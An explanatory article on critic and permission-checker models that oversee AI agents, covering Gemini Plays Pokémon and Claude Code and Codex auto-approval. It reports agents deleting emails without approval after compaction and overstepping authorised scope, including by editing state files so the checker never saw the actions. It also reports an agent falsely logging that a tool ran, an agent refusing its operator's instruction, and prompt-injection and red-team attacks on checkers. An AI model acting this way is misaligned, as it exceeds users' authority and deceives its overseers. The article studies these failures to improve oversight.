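# Critic models that review an acting AI agent

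## What is a critic model, and how does it review an acting agent?

A critic model is an AI model that reviews the work of an acting agent, either during the task or afterward. The acting agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing actions, such as running a command or filling in a web form, and reading the results. The critic can be a different model from the agent or a second call to the same model with different instructions. The harness is the software that supplies each model's inputs, runs the agent's actions, and contains the rules for when to call the critic and what to do with its output. Agents can now work alone on a single task for hours, longer than most users will watch, and a critic is one way to keep some check on them.

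### The agent's loop and the context window

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request and its own standing instructions into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the full prompt back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The complete sequence of actions and results is the task's trajectory.

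The prompt gets longer on every pass and can outgrow the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single call, including both input and output. A few hundred tool calls can fill it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models with windows of 400,000 to about a million tokens, on tasks where a single run can produce several hundred thousand tokens.

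The usual remedy is compaction. Before the context window fills up, the harness has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and lets the agent continue from the summary. As *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out, the summary is then the agent's only record of that work, and the model writes the next summary from it. A detail that is dropped once is therefore hard to get back. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, even though the summarising model was explicitly told to keep constraints.

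### Four roles

A summariser writes these condensed histories for the agent or for a critic. It makes no judgments, but every later step depends on the information it keeps. A consistency checker compares two accounts of the same facts, typically a summary and the record it was based on, and flags omissions and contradictions. An adviser sends the agent a message, which the agent may follow or ignore. A permission checker decides whether a proposed action runs.

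In an invented example, a traveller asks an agent to move a trip from Thursday to Friday without losing money. Early on, the agent opens the airline's policy page. Under the policy, a passenger who cancels this kind of ticket gets travel credit but no cash, while a passenger who changes the date pays a $75 fee and keeps the ticket. Eighty steps later, after many searches for Friday flights, the context window is nearly full, so the summariser condenses the history. Its summary includes the line "current ticket is refundable before departure". Working from that line, the agent finds a $410 seat on another airline. It plans to buy the seat, cancel the old ticket and recover the $380 the traveller paid for it.

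A consistency checker that can read both the summary and the saved policy page could flag the word "refundable" and supply the correct rule, and the harness could fix the summary before the agent acts on it. Without the policy page, the checker would be unlikely to catch the error, because the summary and the plan agree.

An adviser that runs before the purchase might write that cancelling gives only credit, that changing the date costs $75, and that the agent should ask the traveller which to do. This helps if the agent follows the advice, but the agent may ignore it and continue because it conflicts with the agent's own summary.

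Finally, suppose a permission checker must approve cancellations. It can refuse this one, which keeps the old ticket valid, but by then the agent has already bought the new seat, so the traveller holds two tickets. If the checker only refuses, the agent also gets no guidance on what to do instead.

Something similar has happened in experiments. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The summary contained an order to remove the function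 everywhere, and the agent broke the code.

Slipstream is a working consistency checker. While the summariser writes, the agent continues for a few steps from the full history. A judge model then checks whether the draft summary preserves the agent's plan and the facts those steps relied on. On coding and web-browsing tasks, this raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction.

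### Design choices

The earliest a critic can run is before the agent acts. In *LLM-Cave*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) put an agent in a grid of rooms with hidden pits and a monster. A critic gave each proposed move a confidence score between 0 and 1 and named a better move if it found one. If the score was above 0.7, the agent's move went ahead. If it was below, the harness substituted the critic's move. This kind of review can prevent a fatal step, but it doubles the number of model calls.

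A critic can also comment after each step, or at intervals, as Slipstream's judge does whenever the harness compacts the history. It can wait until the agent asks for help, which takes little compute, but an agent that has misunderstood the refund rules has no particular reason to ask. Or it can grade finished work, when it has the most evidence but is too late to prevent mistakes.

Developers must also decide what the critic sees. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing critics, whoever judges a step sees what the agent had at that moment, including the list of available tools, and nothing from later steps. A critic running alongside a live agent would be in the same position.

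A critic has more to examine once the work is finished, and results vary widely with what it examines. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared five graders, all using the same underlying model, on 100 personal-assistant tasks. Each grader received an F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures it catches with the share of its failure verdicts that are right. A grader that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65. Two that could inspect the state of the environment, such as saved files and stored values, reached 0.92. The team's own system, SAURON, which also reads the trajectory, reached 0.96.

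This is not a clean comparison, because the graders differ in more than access. Another grader that could read both state and trajectory scored only 0.52. SAURON's designers attribute its lead to a separate step that checks every claim against its source before the claim can support a verdict. Still, the flight case shows the weakness of response-only grading. A critic that reads only the closing message, "You now fly on Friday and the old ticket is refunded", would be satisfied. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes such judges as passive observers that go by how correct an answer looks.

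Some of this checking does not need a model. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a model that judged computer tasks from action records and screenshots with hand-written code that read the application's exact state. The code matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, and the model matched them on 95. A few lines of code could likewise confirm that a Friday booking exists, but it is harder to program a check for whether the traveller would accept credit instead of cash.

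Critics sometimes receive privileged information, meaning facts the agent does not have, such as the correct answer or the grading criteria. This is easy to arrange in training or testing, but there is usually no answer key in live use, so results that depend on one may not carry over.

A critic's output can take several forms. For judge models, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) lists the common ones as a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10, either of which may have a written critique before or after it. The judge can assess each criterion in a separate call or all of them in one. A permission checker must give a verdict that software can act on, while an adviser must write a substantive message. A critic's output can also become training data. In *Re-ReST* (2024), researchers trained a separate "reflector" model, then trained the agent on data generated by both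 models.

### Miss rate, false-block rate and AUROC

The miss rate is the share of bad actions or outputs that a critic lets through. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are bad. A critic that stops 17 of the 20 has a miss rate of 3 in 20, or 15%. If it also stops 49 of the 980 acceptable actions, its false-block rate is 5%. About three in four of the critic's blocks (49 of 66) are then mistakes, even though both rates seem decent.

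When bad actions are rare, many of a critic's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low, which affects how to read published results. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in 637 trajectories and paired each with a clean version. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Half the cases in this test were faulty, so nearly every alarm was right. With the same two rates and only 20 bad actions in 1,000, about half of the alarms would be wrong.

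Many critics return a score, so the share of bad actions they catch and the share of acceptable actions they wrongly block both depend on the cut-off the developer sets. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the scores without fixing a cut-off. The curve plots the catch rate against the false-block rate at every possible cut-off. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad action gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting as half.

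Suppose a critic gives three bad actions scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four acceptable ones scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad action has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of one bad and one acceptable action, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the critic blocks everything above 0.5, it misses one of the three bad actions and blocks one of the four acceptable ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 removes the false block, but the critic then misses two of the three bad actions. The AUROC is 0.83 at both cut-offs, so anyone running the critic also needs the miss rate and the false-block rate at the cut-off they plan to use.

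### Origins, and the case for a separate critic

Critic models for agents grew out of work on models that revise their own output, a method Anthropic's Constitutional AI used in 2022 to produce training data. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write a draft, then give feedback on it and revise it up to four times, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used an actor, an evaluator that scores each attempt, and a self-reflection model that writes a lesson for the actor to read before the next attempt. Its agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. In that run, however, a hand-written rule identified failing attempts as those that repeated the same action with the same result more than three times or took more than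 30 actions. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gave a Minecraft-playing agent a separate critic, a second instance of GPT-4 that received the agent's state and task, judged whether the agent had succeeded, and suggested what to do if it had not. The essay *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, which cites *Voyager*, proposed the same arrangement as a safety measure. Fresh instances of a model would be prompted to consider how an agent's plan could fail and its worst possible side effect, and the system would turn to a human if the likely harm was too great. Since then, OpenAI has trained CriticGPT, a dedicated critic of code, and companies have put permission checkers into commercial coding agents.

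One argument for using a separate critic was that models often reviewed their own work badly. Self-Refine raised GPT-4's accuracy in mathematics only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback, which in ChatGPT's case amounted to "everything looks good" on 94% of problems. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that when GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to grade-school maths problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

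The essay on internal review argues that a fresh instance is likely to do better because it took no part in the reasoning that led to the plan, so it can inherit bias only from the plan's description. A harmful plan would also have to get past several instances. Developers might adopt the check willingly because it catches ineffective plans as well as dangerous ones. The essay acknowledges that a reviewer has the blind spots of its underlying model, and that developers will be tempted to weaken a reviewer that vetoes too much.

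*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) later tested something close to this reasoning. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. The models evidently could fix these errors but often didn't when the errors appeared as their own. Giving the text to a critic removes this obstacle, because the critic reads the text as input and not as its own reply.

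It is less clear how much that helps in practice. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Appending "Wait" after a planted error closed 89.3% of the gap without a second model. Using more copies of a model does not necessarily help either. Huang and colleagues had three copies criticise one another over two rounds, producing nine responses in all, and the copies scored 83.0% on the maths problems. A majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

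A stronger argument for a separate critic is that it can have evidence the agent lacks, such as the full policy page in the flight example. Self-Refine offers some support, since its gains in math rose to more than five points when an external source identified the wrong answers.

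## How does a critic follow a task that runs for thousands of steps?

The record of a long task outgrows the critic's context window, just as it outgrows the agent's. A critic that works from the agent's summaries inherits their errors, and one that reads only recent steps may miss where a mistake began. Both problems came up in Gemini Plays Pokémon, a 2025 project in which a Google model played an entire video game while a second copy of the model reviewed its play.

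### The Gemini Plays Pokémon harness

On March 28, 2025, Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming an AI agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as it played Pokémon Blue, a Game Boy role-playing game of towns, mazes and battles. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and Zhang's project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), describe the setup.

On each turn, the harness takes a screenshot from an emulator, draws a grid over it and reads some facts from the game's memory, such as the player's position and the state of the team. It sends all this to the agent, which chooses buttons to press or calls a helper. The harness presses the buttons, waits for the game to update and starts again. The agent was bad at reading the Game Boy screen, so most of the useful information reached it as text. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, the agent played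 about as well as before. The harness also keeps a text map that records each tile the player has explored, its type and the number of visits.

For longer-term memory, the agent maintains a list of goals. Three are ranked by priority, and others cover areas such as exploration, team composition and contingency plans. About every 100 turns, the harness replaces the recent messages with a summary. Every 1,000 turns, it compresses the accumulated summaries again. By turn 5,000, an event from turn 50 has been summarized once and compressed up to five more times, and may have been lost.

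Three other instances of Gemini assist the agent. The pathfinder plans routes by simulating a search algorithm in its reasoning, and has found paths of up to 150 actions. The boulder strategist solves puzzles where the player pushes boulders onto switches. Both have narrow prompts and run only when the agent calls them.

The third instance, Guidance Gemini, is the critic. It runs every 25 turns, whether or not the agent requests it, and reviews the last 100 actions. It tries to point out mistakes and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and writes a "Walkthrough" suggesting what to do next. Neither document mentions that it can block a button press, so it is an adviser rather than a permission checker.

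Because the reviews overlap, most actions should appear in four of them, and a mistake the critic misses at first may be easier to see 25 turns later. But according to *Gemini 2.5*, the critic sees the same context as the agent. It gets the agent's goals, summaries and recent actions, and has no separate record of anything older.

### Two finished runs, but no test of the critic

The agent completed the game on May 2, after 813 hours. Zhang was still building the harness during the run. On April 14 he added the pathfinder, which got the agent through a maze in the Rocket Hideout, according to the essay *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* He changed the prompt to discourage routes that crossed several floors because he noticed the agent starting to hallucinate. He added the boulder strategist after the agent had solved two of four puzzles by itself and slowed down on the rest.

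Zhang's page describes his interventions as general improvements, except that he told the agent it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. The essay mentions another exception. When the agent was lost in the Rocket Hideout, Zhang told it directly to stay on one floor and solve the maze, but it refused and left the floor.

A second run began on May 22, with a fixed harness and no planned interventions. It took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first run, even though it included a difficult optional dungeon that the first run skipped. In the Safari Zone, where the player pays for each visit and gets only 500 steps, the agent needed 5 attempts instead of 17.

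The second run is good evidence that the whole system worked, since the agent finished a very long task without a person repairing the harness. How much the critic contributed is unknown, because neither document reports a run with Guidance Gemini switched off. The second run also had a newer version of the model, tools that were complete from the first hour, and an instruction to play as if the game were completely new. Any of these could account for the time saved. Google's report also compares models on a fixed harness, where the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even fairly simple paths, but that comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

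A proper test would run the same model and harness many times with the critic and many times without, because luck matters a lot. The essay describes a failed Safari Zone trip in which the agent couldn't accept an item it needed because its inventory happened to be full, and suggests at least ten full playthroughs for a rigorous benchmark. At 406.5 hours each, ten runs with the critic and ten without would take 8,130 hours, or about 339 days. A faster test would save the game at places where the agent tends to get stuck, then restart from there with and without a critique, but it would miss any slow effect of the critiques on later goals and summaries.

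### Context poisoning

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In two later remakes, the guard instead wants an item called TEA, which does not exist in the original. The agent mixed up the versions and set out to find the TEA at several points. It spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

A mistake like this would do limited damage if it disappeared with the old messages. But suppose the agent writes "find the TEA" into its goals. The next summary includes the search for the TEA, and the next compression keeps it because it looks like the agent's main current task. The agent now reads the same claim in several places, as if it were established fact. This repetition isn't evidence for the claim, since every copy comes from the same error. Correcting only the summary may not help, because the agent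 can copy the claim back from its goals.

*Gemini 2.5* calls this context poisoning and reports that it can take a very long time to undo. In one example, the agent hoped that walking into a house and out again would make a guard move. In another, it let its whole team faint so that the game would send it back to the nearest Pokémon Center. This cost half its money, and it could simply have left.

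The report lists Guidance Gemini, the critic meant to catch such errors, as one of the causes of the agent's fixations. This is unsurprising, because the critic read the same goals and summaries as the agent, and its walkthroughs came from the same model's memory of its training data. Zhang warns on his page that these walkthroughs "can often be incorrect or incomplete". He considered supplying an external walkthrough but decided against it to keep the experiment fair. A critic that confuses the original game with the remake could recommend the TEA even if the agent had never thought of it, so giving a second copy of a model fresh instructions and an empty context is not enough to make it independent.

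For the second run, Zhang told the agent to disregard what it remembered about events and item locations. This seems to have prevented several hallucinations, but the report notes that it may also have removed useful knowledge in a few critical places. Keeping more of the original history may not solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts over a million tokens, but once the context grew well beyond 100,000, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. Google's report calls this observation anecdotal.

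### PokéAgent and checks against the game

A later project gave its critics some evidence from outside the agent's own account. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark and competition in which one track is a race through Pokémon Emerald up to the first major battle. In the organisers' harness, a reflection sub-agent compares the situation with map data and a knowledge base when the main agent is stuck. A verification sub-agent independently checks whether an objective is complete, because the main agent sometimes moves on too early.

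Independent checks matter here because the compacted history is mostly the agent's version of events. After roughly 20 turns, the harness discards game states that it treats as redundant but keeps the model's replies and summaries of its actions. The knowledge base has a similar weakness, since it stores what the agent has recorded as discoveries. The map data is therefore the safer of the reflection sub-agent's two sources.

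With this harness, Gemini 3 Flash finished the route in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human player. Without a harness, leading models made practically no progress. Karten and colleagues argue that reflection keeps one mistake from leading to a string of worse ones. They say that Gemini Plays Pokémon and similar projects, unlike their own system, have no explicit way to evaluate their own decisions. That description overlooks Guidance Gemini, which was already reviewing play every 25 turns in mid-2025. They also report no run with reflection, verification or memory removed from the harness, so its success can't be attributed to any one of them.

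They did find something like context poisoning in another family of models, Claude. Once false information entered the context, the model followed the wrong path for a long time. Giving the team's agent access to a wiki also sometimes lowered its performance, because the agent retrieved contradictory facts or applied advice meant for a different version of the game. The team left the wiki out of the final baseline.

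One competing team, Deepest, listed three tools for its agent, none of which was a critic. It gave the agent a guidebook with advice for each stage of the route, and limited the memory tool to the last ten conversation turns to keep stale notes from accumulating. The agent finished in 649 steps, the fewest of the six entries that completed the route, although it ranked fifth by time. One entry is weak evidence, but accurate guidance for the right game may have provided some of the help that Zhang wanted from Guidance Gemini.

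### Continual Harness

In the first Gemini run, Zhang watched the stream and repaired the harness by hand. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a model called the Refiner. The agent starts with only screen images, a text map of the visible area and the buttons. At regular intervals, the Refiner reads the latest stretch of the trajectory and looks for signs of failure, such as walking in circles, failed tool calls or stalled objectives. It then makes four passes over the harness, rewriting the system prompt and adding, editing or deleting sub-agents, memory entries and skills, which are reusable routines that can include code. The agent continues from the same point in the game with the revised harness.

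A critic that edits the agent's system prompt has more influence than one that only gives advice, because a bad edit keeps affecting the agent until a later edit removes it. The Refiner also runs on the same model as the agent.

The team tested the method on Pokémon Red and Emerald, with at least three runs in each condition. They compared it with a minimal harness, which had no Refiner, and with an expert harness that people had built by hand. On both games, Continual Harness needed fewer button presses than the minimal harness to reach each milestone, and it closed more than half of the gap to the expert one. The results depended heavily on the model, as the median scores on Emerald make clear:

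| Gemini 3 model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% of milestones for $215 | 100% for $130, starting from scratch |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, starting with a harness from an earlier run |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13% in all variants, at similar or higher cost |

With the Refiner, the strongest model finished more cheaply, but the weakest, Flash-Lite, did worse. Karten and colleagues conclude that the method fails below a minimum level of capability. Flash-Lite had to diagnose its own play, and a model that plays badly is probably also bad at that.

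In an appendix on "Harness Ablations", the team tries to attribute the gains to particular components. The evidence comes mostly from usage logs, whereas an ablation normally removes one component and measures the change. Agents used navigation skills hundreds of times in a 24-hour run, and their routes went from nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible path to less than 10% longer. The team credits skills with most of the improvement over the minimal harness. Memory seems to have mattered less, since agents starting from scratch wrote many entries and rarely looked them up. Usage counts can't separate the effect of skills from that of critique, though, because the Refiner repaired those skills after diagnosing what had gone wrong.

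Another comparison comes closer to isolating critique. Two variants start with the harness from an earlier successful run, which stays frozen in one while the Refiner keeps changing it in the other. Navigation skills with continued refinement were at least as good throughout as those with the frozen harness. The paper reports conflicting results for overall progress in Pokémon Red. In the main text, the variant with continued refinement is ahead of runs from scratch at every milestone. In the appendix, it falls behind them, and then behind the minimal harness, after newly written sub-agents displace the inherited ones. Even a consistent result would have measured only the combined effect of the Refiner's work. Neither this project nor PokéAgent has measured the separate effects of memory, reflection and critique.

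### What a critic should read directly

Karten and colleagues also document a failure from Zhang's later run on Pokémon Yellow Legacy, a modified version of Pokémon Yellow. On August 29, 2025, the agent wanted to fly to the Power Plant, where the game doesn't let players fly. It wrote a small tool to operate the menu, and a note in its memory that it must use the tool and "trust its output". The harness would run the tool only if the agent entered "tool" in the field for button presses. The agent entered "Down" instead, so the harness pressed Down without running the tool. The agent recorded that the tool had run successfully and that the tool had recommended Down.

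The agent sent the same faulty request 842 times. The episode lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, and ended only when the agent had scrolled through every destination and returned to the first. During the loop, the agent was completing a mandatory self-assessment with a heading on untested assumptions and confirmation bias, but it mentioned the risk and continued anyway. A critic that read only this reasoning would have seen a plausible plan and a tool that seemed to work.

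The harness's log would have shown that the tool never ran. A critic therefore needs the log of what the software executed and what came back, separate from the agent's description. It also needs the current state of the environment, such as the player's inventory and position, and the user's original instructions, since summaries can omit those too, as happened in the email-deletion experiment.

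A critic that sees a window of 100 actions can spot a loop like this but can't explain it. After a few hundred turns, the window contains almost nothing except presses of Down, and the moment when the agent adopted its false assumption is far outside it. The critic should be able to search the full saved log for that moment, which is more practical than reading all of it. A simple counter would be enough to detect the repetition. The Pokémon harness already counted visits to each tile, and it could count identical requests the same way.

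The critic still has to see the agent's goals and summaries to understand its choices, but it should treat them as claims to check. The harness could help by attaching to each important claim the turn number of the game text or result that supports it. The goal "Find the TEA" would have no such reference, and a search of the saved dialogue and inventory would find nothing. The item might still exist in an unexplored part of the game, but the critic could at least tell the agent that the goal is based only on memory.

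## Can a critic decide which actions an agent may take?

Earlier coding agents stopped before most commands and asked the user for approval. A permission checker is a model that makes that decision in the user's place. Anthropic introduced one in March 2026 with auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex.

Both companies argue that many users had stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted. Many users had also written standing rules to avoid the prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". A Python program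 can do almost anything, so this rule nearly switches approval off. For these users, the realistic alternative to having a model check commands is having no check.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit the project folder and run local commands but has no network access. Auto-review runs only when the agent asks to exceed these limits, for instance to contact a website, edit a file elsewhere on the computer, run a command with wider permissions, or use an outside tool that requires approval. Without Auto-review, a person would have to review each request.

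The reviewer is a second Codex agent with narrower instructions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it receives the user's messages, the acting agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact action awaiting approval. It does not see the acting agent's hidden reasoning. It can look things up with read-only commands, though it rarely does. Because it considers the user's intent as well as the likely damage, it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly asked for.

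When the reviewer denies a request, the harness sends the agent the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, the harness interrupts the agent's work on the user's latest message. The user can overrule a denial, but the agent may then retry only that exact action, once. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users waive that kind of denial.

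OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, without review. It asked to leave the sandbox for the other 720, and Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. The agent continued in a safer way after four denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests.

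### Auto mode in Claude Code

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts actions by type rather than depending on a sandbox. It decides some cases immediately using the user's rules, although it suspends allow rules as broad as the "python" one. The agent can read files and edit most files inside the project without a check, since version control lets the user review those edits later. Nearly everything else goes to the checker, which Anthropic calls a classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, file changes outside the project, and tasks that the agent delegates to other agents.

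The classifier reads much less than OpenAI's reviewer. According to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of those calls. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removed the results because they are the main route for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read.

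Restoring the prose and results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent trying to finish its task goes beyond what the user would approve. But without the prose and results, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a query or made it up.

Each check has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the same model considers it again, reasoning before it decides. The default rules cover more than twenty kinds of action, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside the company, and changes to shared infrastructure. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data,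 and the classifier blocked the agent's attempt to assign a role with full administrative control.

A blocked agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, the reason in most sessions is now just the name of the rule that the action broke. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. At launch, Claude Code ended runs that had no user to ask, such as scheduled jobs, when they reached either limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

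Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push", and the classifier will block actions that break them. But the classifier rereads these limits from the transcript at each check, so compaction can erase them. Compaction made the agent in the email-deletion experiment lose the user's instruction, and here it could make the agent and the classifier lose a limit at the same time. For limits that must hold, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software enforces without using a model.

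Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. Later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

### The developers' tests

OpenAI measured usability on real requests and safety mostly on synthetic ones, because its internal traffic contains few dangerous actions. In a March 2026 sample of requests to leave the sandbox, Auto-review approved 99.1%. This approval rate doesn't measure accuracy by itself, since a checker that approved everything would score 100%. Users had approved all the requests in this sample, so the remaining 0.9% is roughly a false-block rate. The true rate would be lower if users had approved some of those requests carelessly.

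The safety test for overeager actions covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Auto-review denied 90.3% of these synthetic cases, but Trębacz and colleagues don't state how many there were. The figure also applies only to actions that reach the reviewer. An agent can do damage inside the sandbox, for example by overwriting good code in the project folder, without triggering a review.

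Anthropic's March post reports that the full pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, which came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from things agents actually tried to do, but with only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

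At these rates, if the classifier checks 1,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful, it catches about 8 and misses about 2. It also blocks 0.4% of the 990 harmless actions, or about 4, so a third of its roughly 12 blocks are mistakes. The first stage alone would have caught about 9 of the harmful actions, but with its false-block rate of 8.5%, it would also have blocked about 84 harmless ones. Adding the second stage therefore prevents about 80 mistaken blocks but lets through about one more harmful action.

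To find out whether a person would do better than auto mode, Anthropic hired a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and would have allowed only 6 that they had refused.

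The testers also got worse during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

This is strong evidence that people who click through prompts make poor checkers, but weaker evidence of how good auto mode is. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer on a live system. The commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them an easy case for a model. Anthropic reports no false-block rate for this experiment. In March the company wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still recommended personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude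 Code*, accepted that auto mode beats constant prompting but pointed to the 11% it missed and asked for more independent confirmation.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, which are presumably worse than average.

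Outside firms tested resistance to deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared attacks that had worked. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is mostly due to the models themselves, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off.

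The same tests are more informative about Auto-review. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the checker seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic commissioned this study of a competitor's product, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

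### Ambiguous requests

Most of the dangerous commands in these tests looked dangerous from their text alone. But an agent can also take an ordinary action on the wrong object. If a user writes "cancel my job" and several jobs have similar names, canceling any one of them looks equally routine.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the AmPermBench benchmark for such cases. It has 128 prompts about running software systems: cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files and branches (parallel versions of a code base). Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but may leave open which objects the agent should touch, how far it may go or how risky the operation is. The team ran Claude Code in auto mode and judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

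Part of the problem was that the classifier never saw 36.8% of the 253 actions, because the agent made them by editing project files. When the expected command for deleting old files was missing, for example, agents edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. The miss rate for that group of tasks was 92.9%. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. A later benchmark, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), found that overstepping on vague but harmless requests is common across agents and models, so checkers will encounter such actions regularly.

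A larger study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026), investigated why the checkers fail. It tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Each agent ran the 128 AmPermBench tasks and 244 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. A logging layer recorded each action sent to the checker, along with the checker's verdict. Each AmPermBench task has a reference answer that lists the objects the agent may change. The team labelled an action as out of scope if it named any object not on the list, whatever the checker had decided.

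The three agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions, all on AmPermBench. Claude Code's checker blocked 11 of 24 (46%), compared with 37% of authorised actions. The other two checkers blocked out-of-scope actions slightly less often than authorised ones. Qwen Code's blocked 7 of 35 (20%) compared with 31%, and Codex's blocked 6 of 84 (7%) compared with 10%. None of these differences was statistically significant, so on these tasks the checkers' verdicts gave little or no detectable indication of whether an action was in scope.

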